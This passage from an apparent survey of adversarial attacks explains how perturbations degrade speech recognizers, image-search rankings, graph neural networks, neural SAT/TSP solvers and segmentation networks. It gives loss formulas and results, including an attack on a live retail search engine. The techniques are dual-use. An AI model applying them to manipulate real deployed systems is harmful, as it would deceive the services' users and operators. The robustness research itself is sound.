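| Change to speech features | 75.4 | 71.3 | 70.9 |

A tester relying on PGD would have concluded that adversarial training almost solved the problem. Liao and colleagues raised the error rate from 8.7% to 71.3% without switching to a loss closer to word error rate, so the space an attack searches can matter as much as its objective. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the defenses, because they were designed for small additions to the waveform and the feature attack limits the change to the features instead. PGD might also have done better if it had attacked the defended model directly.

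The muting attack causes the highest error rate on the undefended model, and its objective is very simple. It makes Whisper produce its end marker at once, so the transcript is empty. An empty transcript omits every word, so its word error rate is exactly 100%. An attacker can therefore reach that rate by optimizing the probability of a single token. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) found that on smaller Whisper models, better settings make the attack harder to hear while keeping most of its strength. Carlini and Wagner had already found that silence was an easy target on DeepSpeech. It took a distortion of less than −45 dB, far quieter than their average for a chosen phrase.

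How well such attacks transfer depends on the pair of models. Liao and colleagues' adversarial recordings, crafted against Whisper-small, caused word error rates of about 40% on two undefended CTC recognizers. In the opposite direction, *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested four attacks built on CTC models against Whisper-small, and none changed its word error rate by more than about 1.5 percentage points from the normal 4%.

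## 2018 to 2026: attacks on rankings, graphs and combinatorial solvers

An image search engine returns a ranked list. Unlike the words of a transcript, an item's position can't be checked on its own, because it has meaning only relative to the other items. The network scores each item, a sorting step orders the items by score, and evaluators assess only the resulting list, often using one of two metrics.

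Average precision (AP) measures how close the relevant items are to the top. For each relevant item, it takes the share of relevant items among everything ranked at or above that item. It then averages these shares over the set $R$ of relevant items:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\frac{\text{number of relevant items ranked at or above } i}{\text{rank of } i}.$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. With $n^+$ positive and $n^-$ negative examples,

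$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{n^+n^-}\sum_{i=1}^{n^+}\sum_{j=1}^{n^-}\mathbb{1}\big[s_i^+>s_j^-\big].$$

AUC suits classifiers that look for something rare, such as a disease, because a model gains nothing by giving every example the common answer.

Suppose a search returns five photographs with scores of 0.9 (A), 0.7 (B), 0.6 (C), 0.4 (D) and 0.3 (E), and only A and B are relevant. An attacker gradually lowers B's score:

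| B's score | Order | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | A B C D E | 1 | 1 |
| 0.61 | A B C D E | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | A C B D E | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.35 | A C D B E | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 0.20 | A C D E B | 0.700 | 0.500 |

Neither metric changes until B drops below C. That swap and each later one lower AUC by one sixth, while average precision falls by less each time (0.167, then 0.083, then 0.05). The most damaging attack also depends on the metric. Moving E to the top instead of B to the bottom does less damage to AUC, which falls to 0.667, but more to average precision, which falls to 0.583.

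### Moving items in an image search

In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) attacked networks that search by image. Such a network turns every image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks each candidate $c$ by the distance $d(q,c)$ between its embedding and that of the query $q$. A dishonest seller could alter a product photograph to make it appear higher in the results. Someone who intercepts the query could alter the query image instead.

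A candidate's rank depends only on how many items lie closer to the query, so it is as flat as any other count. Zhou and colleagues replaced each comparison with the amount by which it fails. To raise a candidate for a set $Q$ of queries, the attacker uses PGD to find a perturbation $r$ that lowers

$$L=\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{x\in X}\max\big(0,\;d(q,c+r)-d(q,x)\big),$$

where $X$ contains all the items in the database. A term reaches zero once the altered candidate is closer to the query than $x$ is.

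With a single query, an attacker who ignored these comparisons and simply moved the candidate closer to the query would take the same steps. The attacker changes only $c$, so every $d(q,x)$ is fixed, and the gradient is that of $d(q,c+r)$ multiplied by the number of items still ahead of the candidate. PGD takes the sign of the gradient, which removes the multiplier.

With several queries, the loss weights each query by the number of items ahead of the candidate, which can favor the wrong query. Suppose 900 items are far ahead of the candidate for one query and 100 are barely ahead for another. The loss gives the first query nine times the weight of the second, although a small change could overtake only the 100 items in the second.

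In practice the attack worked well without a better objective. Zhou and colleagues tested it on Stanford Online Products, a set of 120,000 product photographs from eBay, with a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single query, the attack raised a randomly chosen candidate from the middle of the list to the top 0.0% on average. An attack meant to lower a candidate's rank moved it from the top 1.9% to 99.7%. With ten queries at once, raised candidates reached 2.6% and lowered ones 99.3%. Handwritten digits were much harder to move: at the same budget a digit rose only from 50% to 44.6%, and getting it to 2.1% took a budget of 0.3.

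Altering the query is harder because it disturbs the whole list, and a customer would notice unrelated results. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the best matches near the top. On the product photographs, the query attack raised one chosen candidate's rank from 50% to 4.8%, but raised ten candidates only to 25.8%, since one query can't easily be close to ten unrelated images. The added term can greatly weaken the attack. On the digits, an attack meant to lower one candidate's rank moved it from 0.5% to 94.1% without the term, but only to 8.6% when the term was heavily weighted.

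Their defense trains the network on images altered to move their embeddings as far as possible in any direction. On the product photographs at a budget of 0.01, a raised candidate then reached 7.5% instead of 0.0%, and a buried one 66.4% instead of 99.7%. At a budget of 0.06, the defense gave almost no protection, and the figures were 0.1% and 97.3%. The defense also reduced the share of ordinary queries with a correct top result from 63.1% to 46.4%. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) proposed another defense, which trains the network to stop attacks from pulling matching and non-matching images together. It also proposed a robustness score that combines several ranking attacks.

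### Choosing the order

An attacker may care more about products' relative order than about their positions in the list. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) let the attacker pick $k$ items from the top of the list and specify their order. This order gives $k(k-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. As before, an attacker with full access to the network alters the query to reduce the summed violations of these comparisons.

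Some of the orders an attacker might choose are impossible. If three embeddings lie on a straight line, no query can be closest to one end, next closest to the other end and farthest from the middle. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured partial success with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the chosen order minus the share in the opposite order. A random order scores 0 on average and a perfect match scores 1.

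An outsider attacking a real shop sees only the first page or so of results, not gradients or distances. For this case, Zhou and colleagues directly maximized a version of tau that also counts a pair as wrong if either item drops off the visible list. One of their search methods, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds random noise to the query image many times and estimates a gradient from the resulting values of tau. Averaging over the noise smooths out the jumps in tau, as it does in the structured probit loss, which adds noise to the weights instead of the image.

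This gives a rare comparison between attacking a surrogate with gradients and attacking the actual metric without them. The results below are for five items, a budget of 4/255 and a fully visible list. The mean rank measures how far the five items slipped. It counts the top position as 0, so it starts at 2.0. The gradient attack took 24 steps, and NES could query the network up to 1,000 times.

| Images | Attack | Tau | Mean rank |
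|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | gradient of the pairwise loss | 0.412 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | NES on tau | 0.416 | 3.1 |
| Stanford Online Products | gradient of the pairwise loss | 0.596 | 7.5 |
| Stanford Online Products | NES on tau | 0.283 | 15.6 |

The gradient attack also has a term for keeping the items near the top, weighted differently for the two datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothes, searching on the metric gave the same tau and disturbed the list less. On the product photographs it did worse in both respects, despite having the right objective. The search couldn't handle the number of pixels, even though Zhou and colleagues had restricted it to a coarse grid.

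Their results for short lists confirm that the search limited the attack. When only the top five product photographs were visible, NES reached a tau of 0.185 at a budget of 2/255 but only 0.030 at 16/255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the best possible attack at 16/255 must be at least as strong as the best at 2/255. If these runs were used to test robustness, they would wrongly suggest that the network withstands the larger change better.

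Zhou and colleagues also attacked JD SnapShop, the live image search of a large Chinese retailer. They changed each pixel by at most one brightness level and sent up to 100 queries per attack. The attacks had a small effect. Across 200 attacks on the ordering of ten items, tau averaged 0.187, which means about 59% of the pairs were in the chosen order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For 25 items, tau averaged 0.039, or about 52% of the pairs.

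### When extra damage to wrong examples counts

AUC is computed over a whole test set, but the attacker normally has a separate budget for each example. In *AdAUC*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that attacks on accuracy may not work against AUC. In their illustration, an attack lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises AUC from 0.714 to 0.762. Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls, so an attack on accuracy could move the score of an already misclassified example in either direction.

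A cross-entropy attack can't raise AUC, because it pushes the scores of positive examples down and those of negative examples up. For a two-class model with a single score, cross-entropy and a smooth version of AUC have gradients in the same direction on each example, so PGD with sign steps produces the same perturbations for both.

By the same reasoning, if every example has its own budget, perturbing each one separately finds the lowest possible AUC. Whatever scores the other examples have, a positive lowers AUC most at the lowest score it can reach, and a negative at the highest. Hou and colleagues write that an attack on AUC doesn't split into separate attacks on single examples, because each positive is paired with every negative, but this pairing isn't an obstacle when the budgets are separate.

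The pairs do cause trouble in training, where a change to the weights moves all the scores together. A test set with 1,000 positive and 9,000 negative examples has nine million pairs. Hou and colleagues build on an earlier method that replaces each comparison with a squared loss, $(1-s_i^++s_j^-)^2$. Averaged over all pairs, this loss depends only on the mean and variance of the scores in each class. It can therefore be written with three extra numbers, $a$, $b$ and $\alpha$:

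$$1+\min_{a,b}\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\overline{(s^+-a)^2}+\overline{(s^--b)^2}+2(1+\alpha)\big(\overline{s^-}-\overline{s^+}\big)-\alpha^2\Big\},$$

where a bar means an average over one class. At the solution, $a$ and $b$ are the two class means and $\alpha$ is $b-a$. Once these numbers are fixed, every example contributes its own term, and a program can train on small batches without forming any pairs. In the five-photograph example, the six squared losses average 0.427, and the formula gives the same value. The true AUC there is a perfect 1, so this loss is still a surrogate.

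To combine the formula with adversarial training, Hou and colleagues must swap the order of the attacker's maximum and the minimum over $a$ and $b$. They justify the swap by subtracting a multiple of the altered input's squared length, which makes the attacker's problem concave if the multiple is large enough.

The tests used two-class versions of standard image sets in which about one example in ten was positive. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training for AUC gave an AUC of 0.528 after a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 0.432 for adversarial training with cross-entropy. Guessing gives 0.5, so neither model was much use under attack. On MNIST the figures were 0.932 and 0.882. The AUC method also did better on clean images, by 0.070 on CIFAR-10 and 0.031 on MNIST, so a good part of its lead is not due to better resistance to attacks.

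Their table also contains a result they don't discuss. AutoAttack is normally a stronger test of classifiers than PGD, but it left a higher AUC than 20-step PGD in 17 of the 18 models they trained, although often by very little. A likely reason is that AutoAttack stops working on an example once the model gets it wrong. This makes sense when the target is accuracy, which can't fall any further on that example, but AUC can still fall if a positive example moves from just below the threshold to the bottom of the list, because it then ranks below more negatives. Maximizing cross-entropy keeps pushing examples the model already gets wrong, which therefore helps an attacker here without weakening the attacks on other examples.

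### Gradients through a sort or a solver

Other rank-based metrics are harder to replace with a simple loss. Average precision, for instance, depends on the items' actual positions in the ranking. Two general methods give a useful gradient when computing the metric requires sorting the network's scores or running a more complicated algorithm on them.

Smoothed ranking uses the fact that an item's rank is one plus the number of items that score higher. Replacing each yes-or-no comparison with an S-shaped curve $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ gives

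$$\widetilde{\mathrm{rank}}_i=1+\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j-s_i}{\tau}\right).$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how gradual the curve is. For photograph B, whose true rank is 2, a temperature of 0.1 gives a smoothed rank of 2.215 and a slope of 3.65, so lowering B's score by 0.01 raises its smoothed rank by about 0.037. More than half of the slope comes from C, the nearest item below. At a temperature of 0.01, the smoothed rank is correct to four decimal places, but the slope drops to 0.005. A better approximation of the rank therefore gives the attacker a smaller gradient to follow. Substituting smoothed ranks into the formula for average precision makes the whole metric differentiable.

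The other method leaves the algorithm as it is and runs it twice. Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, consider a solver that receives a list of costs $w$ and returns the output $\hat y$ with the lowest total cost $w\cdot y$. Given a loss $L$ on the output, the method shifts the costs by a multiple $\lambda$ of the loss's gradient, solves again, and uses the difference:

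$$w'=w+\lambda\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}(\hat y), \qquad y_\lambda=\mathrm{Solver}(w'), \qquad \nabla_w\approx\frac{y_\lambda-\hat y}{\lambda}.$$

The result is the exact gradient of an altered loss, in which slopes replace the jumps. A larger $\lambda$ makes the slopes wider and the altered loss less accurate. The method resembles direct loss minimization, which also takes the difference between two decodings. But this method's second run needs only the loss's gradient with respect to the output, so the loss doesn't have to split into parts.

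*Optimizing Rank-based Metrics with Blackbox Differentiation* (Rolínek, Musil and colleagues, 2019) applies this to sorting, which works because giving the smallest rank to the largest score minimizes the sum of scores times ranks. Suppose an attacker wants to push B down the list. With $\lambda=0.05$, B's shifted score is 0.65, so the order doesn't change and the gradient is zero. With $\lambda=0.2$, B's shifted score is 0.5, B and C swap places, and following the gradient lowers B's score and raises C's. With $\lambda=0.5$, B drops to last place and the gradient also involves D and E. An attacker working on one input therefore needs a $\lambda$ large enough to change the output, as with direct loss minimization.

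Both methods were developed for training. Rolínek and colleagues use theirs to train networks on rank-based metrics, and Vlastelica and colleagues use theirs to build solvers for problems such as shortest paths into networks. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) presents an alternative that needs less computation because it skips the second solver run and treats the solver as if it returned its input unchanged. An attacker could use any of these gradients by continuing the chain rule from the scores back to the image. The ranking attacks of Zhou and colleagues instead rely on pairwise losses or gradient-free searches.

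### One budget for every node

A graph neural network classifies each node in a graph using its own features and those of its neighbors. In the citation network Cora ML, for example, the roughly 2,800 nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the model predicts each paper's topic. Since 2018, researchers have attacked such models by adding or removing edges. Accuracy is a plain average over the nodes, but the attacker's budget can link them. If the attacker may change 5% of all edges, for instance, changes used against one node leave fewer for the others. The usual budget for images instead limits each pixel separately. The labels in a segmentation still can't be attacked independently, because one change to the image affects many labels at once, and the change that flips one may not flip another.

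Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, noticed that attacks aimed at cross-entropy sometimes raised the loss without lowering accuracy. In some runs, accuracy fell at first and then climbed almost back to its clean value while the loss kept rising. They found that the attack had used much of its budget on nodes the network already misclassified.

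They proposed two conditions for a better surrogate loss. It should have zero gradient on misclassified nodes, and among correctly classified nodes its gradient should be largest for those closest to the decision boundary. Attacking nodes in that order is optimal under the simplifying assumptions that changing one node doesn't affect another and that the number of edges needed to flip a node's classification grows with the network's confidence in it.

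The proof is an exchange argument. If a supposedly better plan flips one node and leaves out another that needs fewer edges, swapping the two never uses more edges. For example, if four nodes need 1, 2, 3 and 6 edges to flip, an attacker limited to six edges can flip three nodes by starting with those that need the fewest edges, but only one by attacking the most confident node.

Cross-entropy breaks the first condition. The Carlini-Wagner loss, a common alternative, ignores misclassified nodes but gives equal weight to every correctly classified one. In the worst case, an attack using this loss spreads its budget over confidently classified nodes and flips none of them. Masked cross-entropy, which averages cross-entropy over only the correctly classified nodes, meets both conditions when there are two classes.

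Masked cross-entropy was very effective in a greedy attack, which picks edges by the size of their gradient. On Cora ML, an undefended network classified 82.7% of nodes correctly before the attack. After greedy changes equal in number to 10% of the edges, accuracy fell to 73.6% with cross-entropy and to 64.1% with masked cross-entropy, a drop about twice as large.

The gain disappeared with PGD. PGD gives every possible edge change a weight between 0 and 1, and after each step it subtracts the same amount from all the weights to bring their total back within the budget. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy no longer increases the weights that caused the error, but the subtraction continues until the node is classified correctly again. Geisler and colleagues saw nodes move back and forth across the decision boundary in this way.

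They therefore relaxed the conditions. A loss may keep pushing after a node flips, so that the node ends up safely wrong, as long as the loss levels off and the push is strongest near the boundary on either side. Their choice is the tanh margin. If $z_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $y$ is the true class, then

$$L=\tanh(m),\qquad m=\max_{c\ne y}z_c-z_y .$$

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on a node with two possible classes, measured by its slope with respect to $m$:

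| State of the node | $m$ | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently correct | −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Narrowly correct | −1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.420 |
| Narrowly wrong | 1 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 | 0.420 |
| Confidently wrong | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The tanh margin closely resembles the Houdini loss. If every wrong label has a task loss of 1 and the alternative is always the highest-scoring wrong class, then a node's Houdini loss is $\Phi(m)$, also an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a tie. The bell-curve factor in Houdini's gradient cancels when the attack targets one whole output, but here it determines how the attack divides its budget among the nodes.

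With PGD on the same undefended network, the accuracies in percent were:

| Share of edges changed | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.5 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| 5% | 76.7 | 76.0 | 72.6 |
| 10% | 72.0 | 73.6 | 66.2 |
| 25% | 61.8 | 66.0 | 53.7 |

At a budget of 1%, attacks using the tanh margin loss lowered the network's accuracy by 3.0 points, compared with 1.2 for cross-entropy, a ratio of 2.5. At 25%, the ratio had fallen to 1.4, although the difference had grown from 1.8 to 8.1 points. Geisler and colleagues likewise observe that the choice of loss matters less for large budgets on ordinary undirected graphs.

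The tanh margin's advantage over cross-entropy doesn't always hold when the attack is transferred to another model. Geisler and colleagues built these perturbations on the undefended network and also applied them to defended ones. On two networks designed to resist outlying neighbors, cross-entropy did more damage. When PGD changed 10% of edges, accuracy on the two networks was 74.5% and 74.8% with cross-entropy, and 75.8% and 75.9% with the tanh margin. Perhaps a node that is only just wrong on one network is often right on another, so effort that was wasted against the original network becomes useful after the transfer. An attack aimed directly at the defended networks would test them more fairly.

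The attacks also had to fit in memory. A graph with $n$ nodes has about $n^2$ possible edges, and storing them all would take 24 terabytes for a graph of 2.4 million products. Geisler and colleagues' version of PGD considers a random block of possible edges at a time, keeps the promising ones and replaces the rest. On the product graph, changing about 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 60%, roughly that of a network that ignores the edges.

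### Problems whose answer the attacker knows

When an attacker changes a sentence, its correct translation may change too. This risk is greater in combinatorial problems, where a tiny change can alter the right answer and finding the new one may take a very long time. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Geisler, Sommer and colleagues avoided this by allowing only changes after which they could still prove what the right answer was.

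One of their problems was satisfiability: whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one true entry. For example,

$$(v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \lnot v_3)\land(v_1\lor v_3)$$

is true when $v_1$ and $v_3$ are true and $v_2$ is false. An attacker who knows this solution may add or remove entries freely, provided each clause keeps one entry that the solution makes true. Removing $v_2$ from the first clause and $v_1$ from the second leaves $(v_1\lor\lnot v_3)\land(v_3)$, which the same values still satisfy. The change makes solutions rarer, since 5 of the 8 possible choices worked before and only 2 work now.

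For a formula with no solution, the attacker may delete entries as long as no clause becomes empty, because deleting entries can't make a clause easier to satisfy. The attacker may also add new clauses or change existing ones, as long as some set of clauses that can't all be satisfied together stays intact.

Their other problem was the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The attacker adds a city $Z$ between two neighboring stops $P$ and $Q$ on the best route. The extra distance is

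$$\omega(P,Z)+\omega(Z,Q)-\omega(P,Q),$$

where $\omega$ is the distance between two cities. If the detour to $Z$ would be longer between any other pair of cities, the extended route is the new optimum. To see why, take any route through all the cities and remove $Z$. What remains is at least as long as the old best route, and the detour to $Z$ was at least as long as the one between $P$ and $Q$.

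Geisler and colleagues attacked three neural networks that others had trained to solve combinatorial problems. One of them, NeuroSAT, predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. Its accuracy on formulas with 10 to 40 variables was 89.1%. Random changes of the size allowed to the attacker lowered this to 86.4%, while the attack lowered it to 50.0%. On satisfiable formulas alone, changing 0.2% of the entries was enough to make NeuroSAT wrong more than half the time, and changing 5% brought its accuracy below 20%.

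Formulas without a solution were harder to attack. NeuroSAT's designers suspect that it answers yes only when it has found a solution. That would explain the difference, because hiding a solution is easier than making one appear. The attack that deletes entries still fooled NeuroSAT on about 30% of these formulas.

Every altered formula is a valid problem with a known answer, so unnatural inputs can't explain these failures. Geisler and colleagues suggest that the network learned an easier version of the task, or features that happen to correlate with the right answer in its training data. A program that quickly generates problems together with their answers can cover only a limited and easier part of all satisfiability problems. They also report that the altered problems were hard specifically for the network under attack, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the attack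 simply produces harder formulas, as in the example above.

Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every satisfiability problem, so a network of fixed size should fail on some of them. The attacker needed only small changes to reach a failure, which is more informative than the fact that failures exist.

Further training on altered formulas helped only a little. Accuracy under attack rose from 50.0% to 54.0%, while training with 10% more ordinary formulas gave 49.6%. Accuracy on much larger formulas, with 100 to 300 variables, rose from 64.4% to 67.0%. Accuracy on an outside collection of problems fell from 66.1% to 63.7%, but this change was within the variation between runs.

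Cross-entropy is a reasonable objective for single labels, including yes-or-no answers. NeuroSAT gives yes-or-no answers, as does a second network that decides whether a route below a given length exists. Adding five cities fooled the second network in most cases where such a route existed.

The third network, ConvTSP, gives each possible edge a probability, and a search then assembles a route from the likely edges. The natural metric is the optimality gap, the percentage by which the route exceeds the shortest one. Geisler and colleagues wanted to maximize this gap but found it hard to pass gradients back through the search, so they maximized cross-entropy over the edges and reported the gap. A higher cross-entropy doesn't always mean a larger gap. If two neighboring cities on the route are very close together, visiting them in the opposite order changes two edges but hardly changes the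 length. Cross-entropy penalizes that swap much like a long detour, and it also penalizes a different route of exactly the same length.

Adding five cities to 20-city problems raised the gap above 2%. A simple rule for building routes has a gap of 2.3% on ordinary problems, so the attacked network still did about as well. An attack on the gap itself might do more damage. The two-run gradient of Vlastelica and colleagues is one way to try this, although its derivation assumes an exact solver and ConvTSP's search is approximate.

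## 2017 to 2026: segmentation attacks and the pixels already wrong

An attacker on a segmentation network tries to change the predicted labels of as many pixels as possible, often out of more than 100,000, with one small change to the image. As with the nodes of a graph, the attacker has to decide whether to keep targeting pixels that are already misclassified. Two papers from 2017 made opposite choices, and most segmentation attacks since then differ mainly in how they handle these pixels.

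### Two attacks from 2017

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, dropped a pixel from the attack as soon as the network got it wrong. Their method, dense adversary generation, pairs every class with a randomly chosen wrong class for each image, so that a pixel with true class $y_i$ gets a wrong class $y'_i$ to aim for. At each step the program finds the set $T$ of pixels that the network still labels correctly and moves the image along

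$$r=\sum_{i\in T}\big[\nabla_x z_{i,y'_i}-\nabla_x z_{i,y_i}\big],$$

where $z_{i,s}$ is the network's score for class $s$ at pixel $i$. No color value moves by more than half a brightness level per step. The attack stops when $T$ is empty or after 200 steps, and a pixel that drifts back to its true class rejoins the set.

The attack has no fixed perturbation budget, but its changes stayed small, at about 0.003 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. On photographs from Pascal VOC, the mIoU of FCN-VGG, an early segmentation network, fell from 65.5% to 4.1% after an average of 54 steps. When Xie and colleagues randomly reordered the rows and columns of the perturbation, mIoU stayed at 65.5%, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern, not its size. The remaining 4.1% may come almost entirely from the background class. The attack did not target background pixels, and with 21 classes, an IoU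 of 86% for background and zero for every other class would average to 4.1%.

They concluded that an attacker can thoroughly confuse a segmentation network and control what it outputs. How well the perturbations transferred to other networks depended on the architecture. Perturbations built on FCN-VGG lowered the mIoU of another network with the same VGG core from 70.7% to 45.2%, but they lowered the mIoU of a network with a different core only from 76.1% to 74.0%.

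*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) applied standard classifier attacks to the cross-entropy over all pixels, including those already wrong. Its iterative attacks used the step rule of Kurakin and colleagues, which gives 10 steps at a budget of 8 levels and 36 at a budget of 32. The main iterative attack reported targets the class with the lowest predicted probability at each pixel and lowers the cross-entropy for that class. This loss has almost no gradient on a pixel that confidently has the target label, but it still has one on a pixel with any other wrong label, even though that pixel already counts as an error.

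They concluded from these attacks that networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are "inherently more robust" than older designs, and they recommended which models to prefer where safety matters. The most robust was a version of Deeplab v2 that processes each image at three sizes. Under the iterative attack with a budget of 8 levels, it kept 21.5% of its normal IoU, compared with 15.5% for the same network at full size only.

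Ten attack steps are weak evidence for Arnab and colleagues' claim about inherent robustness, and one of their own results gave reason to doubt it. On Cityscapes, a single-step attack did more damage at large budgets than the iterative attack did. The iterative attack can reach every image that the single step can reach, so the scores measured under it must have been above the true worst case. Arnab and colleagues called the result unexpected and suggested that the training data might explain it.

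Randomly compressing, blurring or recoloring the image before segmentation seemed to be a good defense for Deeplab v2 until the attack averaged its gradient over ten random transformations. Compression and blurring then helped only slightly, and recoloring no longer helped at all.

Matyasko and colleagues write that early attacks of this kind created a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. Arnab and colleagues mainly compared segmentation networks with one another, but a weak attack can distort that comparison too if it works better on some designs than on others.

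### How hard each pixel pulls

To see where summed cross-entropy directs its effort, take one pixel whose true class $y$ has probability $p$. The derivative of its cross-entropy with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the true class. The squared length of this gradient is therefore

$$\|\nabla_z L_{\text{CE}}\|^2=(1-p)^2+\sum_{k\ne y}p_k^2 .$$

The sum is smallest when the wrong classes share the remaining probability $1-p$ equally, and it can't exceed $1-p$, because $p_k^2\le p_k$. With $K$ classes, this gives the bounds that Croce and colleagues use:

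$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2\;\le\;\|\nabla_z L_{\text{CE}}\|^2\;\le\;(1-p)^2+(1-p).$$

Both bounds grow as $p$ falls, but the upper one is loose for pixels the model classifies confidently. The sum of the squares of positive numbers is at most the square of their sum, so the squared length is also at most $2(1-p)^2$. For the 21 classes of Pascal VOC, the length is therefore between 1.02 and 1.41 times $1-p$.

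A pixel's influence on the attack is thus roughly $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the pixel's true class. This is about 0.01 for a correctly labeled pixel with $p = 0.99$ and about 0.99 for a fooled pixel with $p = 0.01$. The attacker wants roughly the opposite, since only the correctly labeled pixel can still add an error. The remedies proposed since 2022 all multiply each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by a weight $w$, which changes its influence to about $w(1-p)$.

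### The remedies as weights

*SegPGD* (2022) gives one weight to all the correct pixels and another to all the wrong ones, and changes both during the attack. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$w=\begin{cases}1-\lambda(t) & \text{if the pixel is correct}\\ \lambda(t) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

The first step ignores pixels that are already wrong. By the last step, both weights are close to one half, which is effectively plain cross-entropy because the sign step removes a common factor. The attack brings wrong pixels back into the loss so that later steps don't accidentally correct them. The paper reports that this method converges better and faster than PGD.

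The schedule shifts the attack's focus away from correct pixels sooner than the formula suggests. In a 300-step attack, $\lambda$ reaches 0.01 at step 7, when a fooled pixel with 1% probability on its true class contributes as much to the gradient as a correct pixel with 99%. The fooled pixel contributes more from step 8 onward, and 33 times as much by the halfway point.

*CosPGD* (2023) uses a weight that rises continuously with the network's confidence in the true class. It passes each of the pixel's class scores through $\sigma$, the S-shaped curve used earlier to smooth ranks, and measures how closely the resulting list points toward the true class:

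$$w=\frac{\sigma(z_y)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma(z_k)^2}} .$$

When there are two classes with equal and opposite scores, this weight is exactly $\sqrt p$. In general, it also depends on the overall level of the scores, which doesn't affect the probabilities. *CosPGD* presents the method as a tool for any pixel-wise prediction task, not only segmentation.

Croce and colleagues proposed two further losses. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, applied here to the network's prediction and the true label. Their formula for its gradient works out as the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

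$$w=\frac p2\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac1p\Big),$$

which goes to zero as $p$ does. For a classifier this would be a serious flaw, as they point out, because the attack could hardly change a confidently wrong prediction. An untargeted attack on segmentation has no reason to change one.

Their other loss is masked cross-entropy, which Geisler and colleagues had tried on graphs. It gives correctly classified pixels a weight of 1 and misclassified pixels a weight of 0. Dense adversary generation had used this mask in 2017, but with a difference of scores instead of cross-entropy. As on graphs, fooled pixels may become correct again once the mask removes them from the loss.

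Matyasko and colleagues turned the weight into an adjustable quantity. Their Tsallis cross-entropy has a parameter $q$:

$$L_q=\frac{1-p^{\,1-q}}{1-q},\qquad \frac{dL_q}{dp}=-p^{-q}=p^{\,1-q}\cdot\Big(-\frac1p\Big).$$

The last factor is the derivative of the ordinary cross-entropy loss $-\log p$, so the weight is $w=p^{1-q}$. As $q$ approaches 1, the weight approaches 1 for every pixel and the loss becomes cross-entropy. For smaller $q$, pixels with a low $p$ get less weight.

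The pull is then about $p^{1-q}(1-p)$, which is small at both ends and largest in between. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\frac{1-q}{p}=\frac{1}{1-p}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^\star=\frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

The attack pushes hardest on pixels whose true class has a probability of 0.75 when $q=-2$, 0.5 when $q=0$, and 0.33 when $q=0.5$. These peaks are exact for two classes, but for more classes they are the peaks of the lower bound, since the actual push also depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability.

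The table compares a confident pixel ($p=0.99$) with a fooled one ($p=0.01$) for two classes with equal and opposite scores. The last column is the fooled pixel's pull divided by the confident pixel's.

| Loss | Weight, confident pixel | Weight, fooled pixel | Ratio of pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| SegPGD, first step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.75 | 0.25 | 33 |
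| CosPGD | 0.995 | 0.100 | 10 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.346 | 0.023 | 6.6 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tsallis, $q=0$ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Tsallis, $q=-2$ | 0.970 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

Under CosPGD and the Jensen-Shannon loss, this fooled pixel still contributes several times more to the gradient than the confident one. The two methods help with pixels that are more badly misclassified. When the model gives the true class a probability of one in a million, the fooled pixel's contribution is 100 times the confident pixel's under cross-entropy, 0.1 times under CosPGD and 0.002 times under Jensen-Shannon.

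At $q=0$ the Tsallis loss is $1-p$. Its sum over the pixels is the expected number of errors if the network drew each label at random from its probabilities. This is the same objective as the expected word error rate for transcripts, but here an attacker can compute it exactly, without sampling. With two classes, the loss at each pixel is an S-shaped function of the margin, like the tanh margin that Geisler and colleagues used on graphs.

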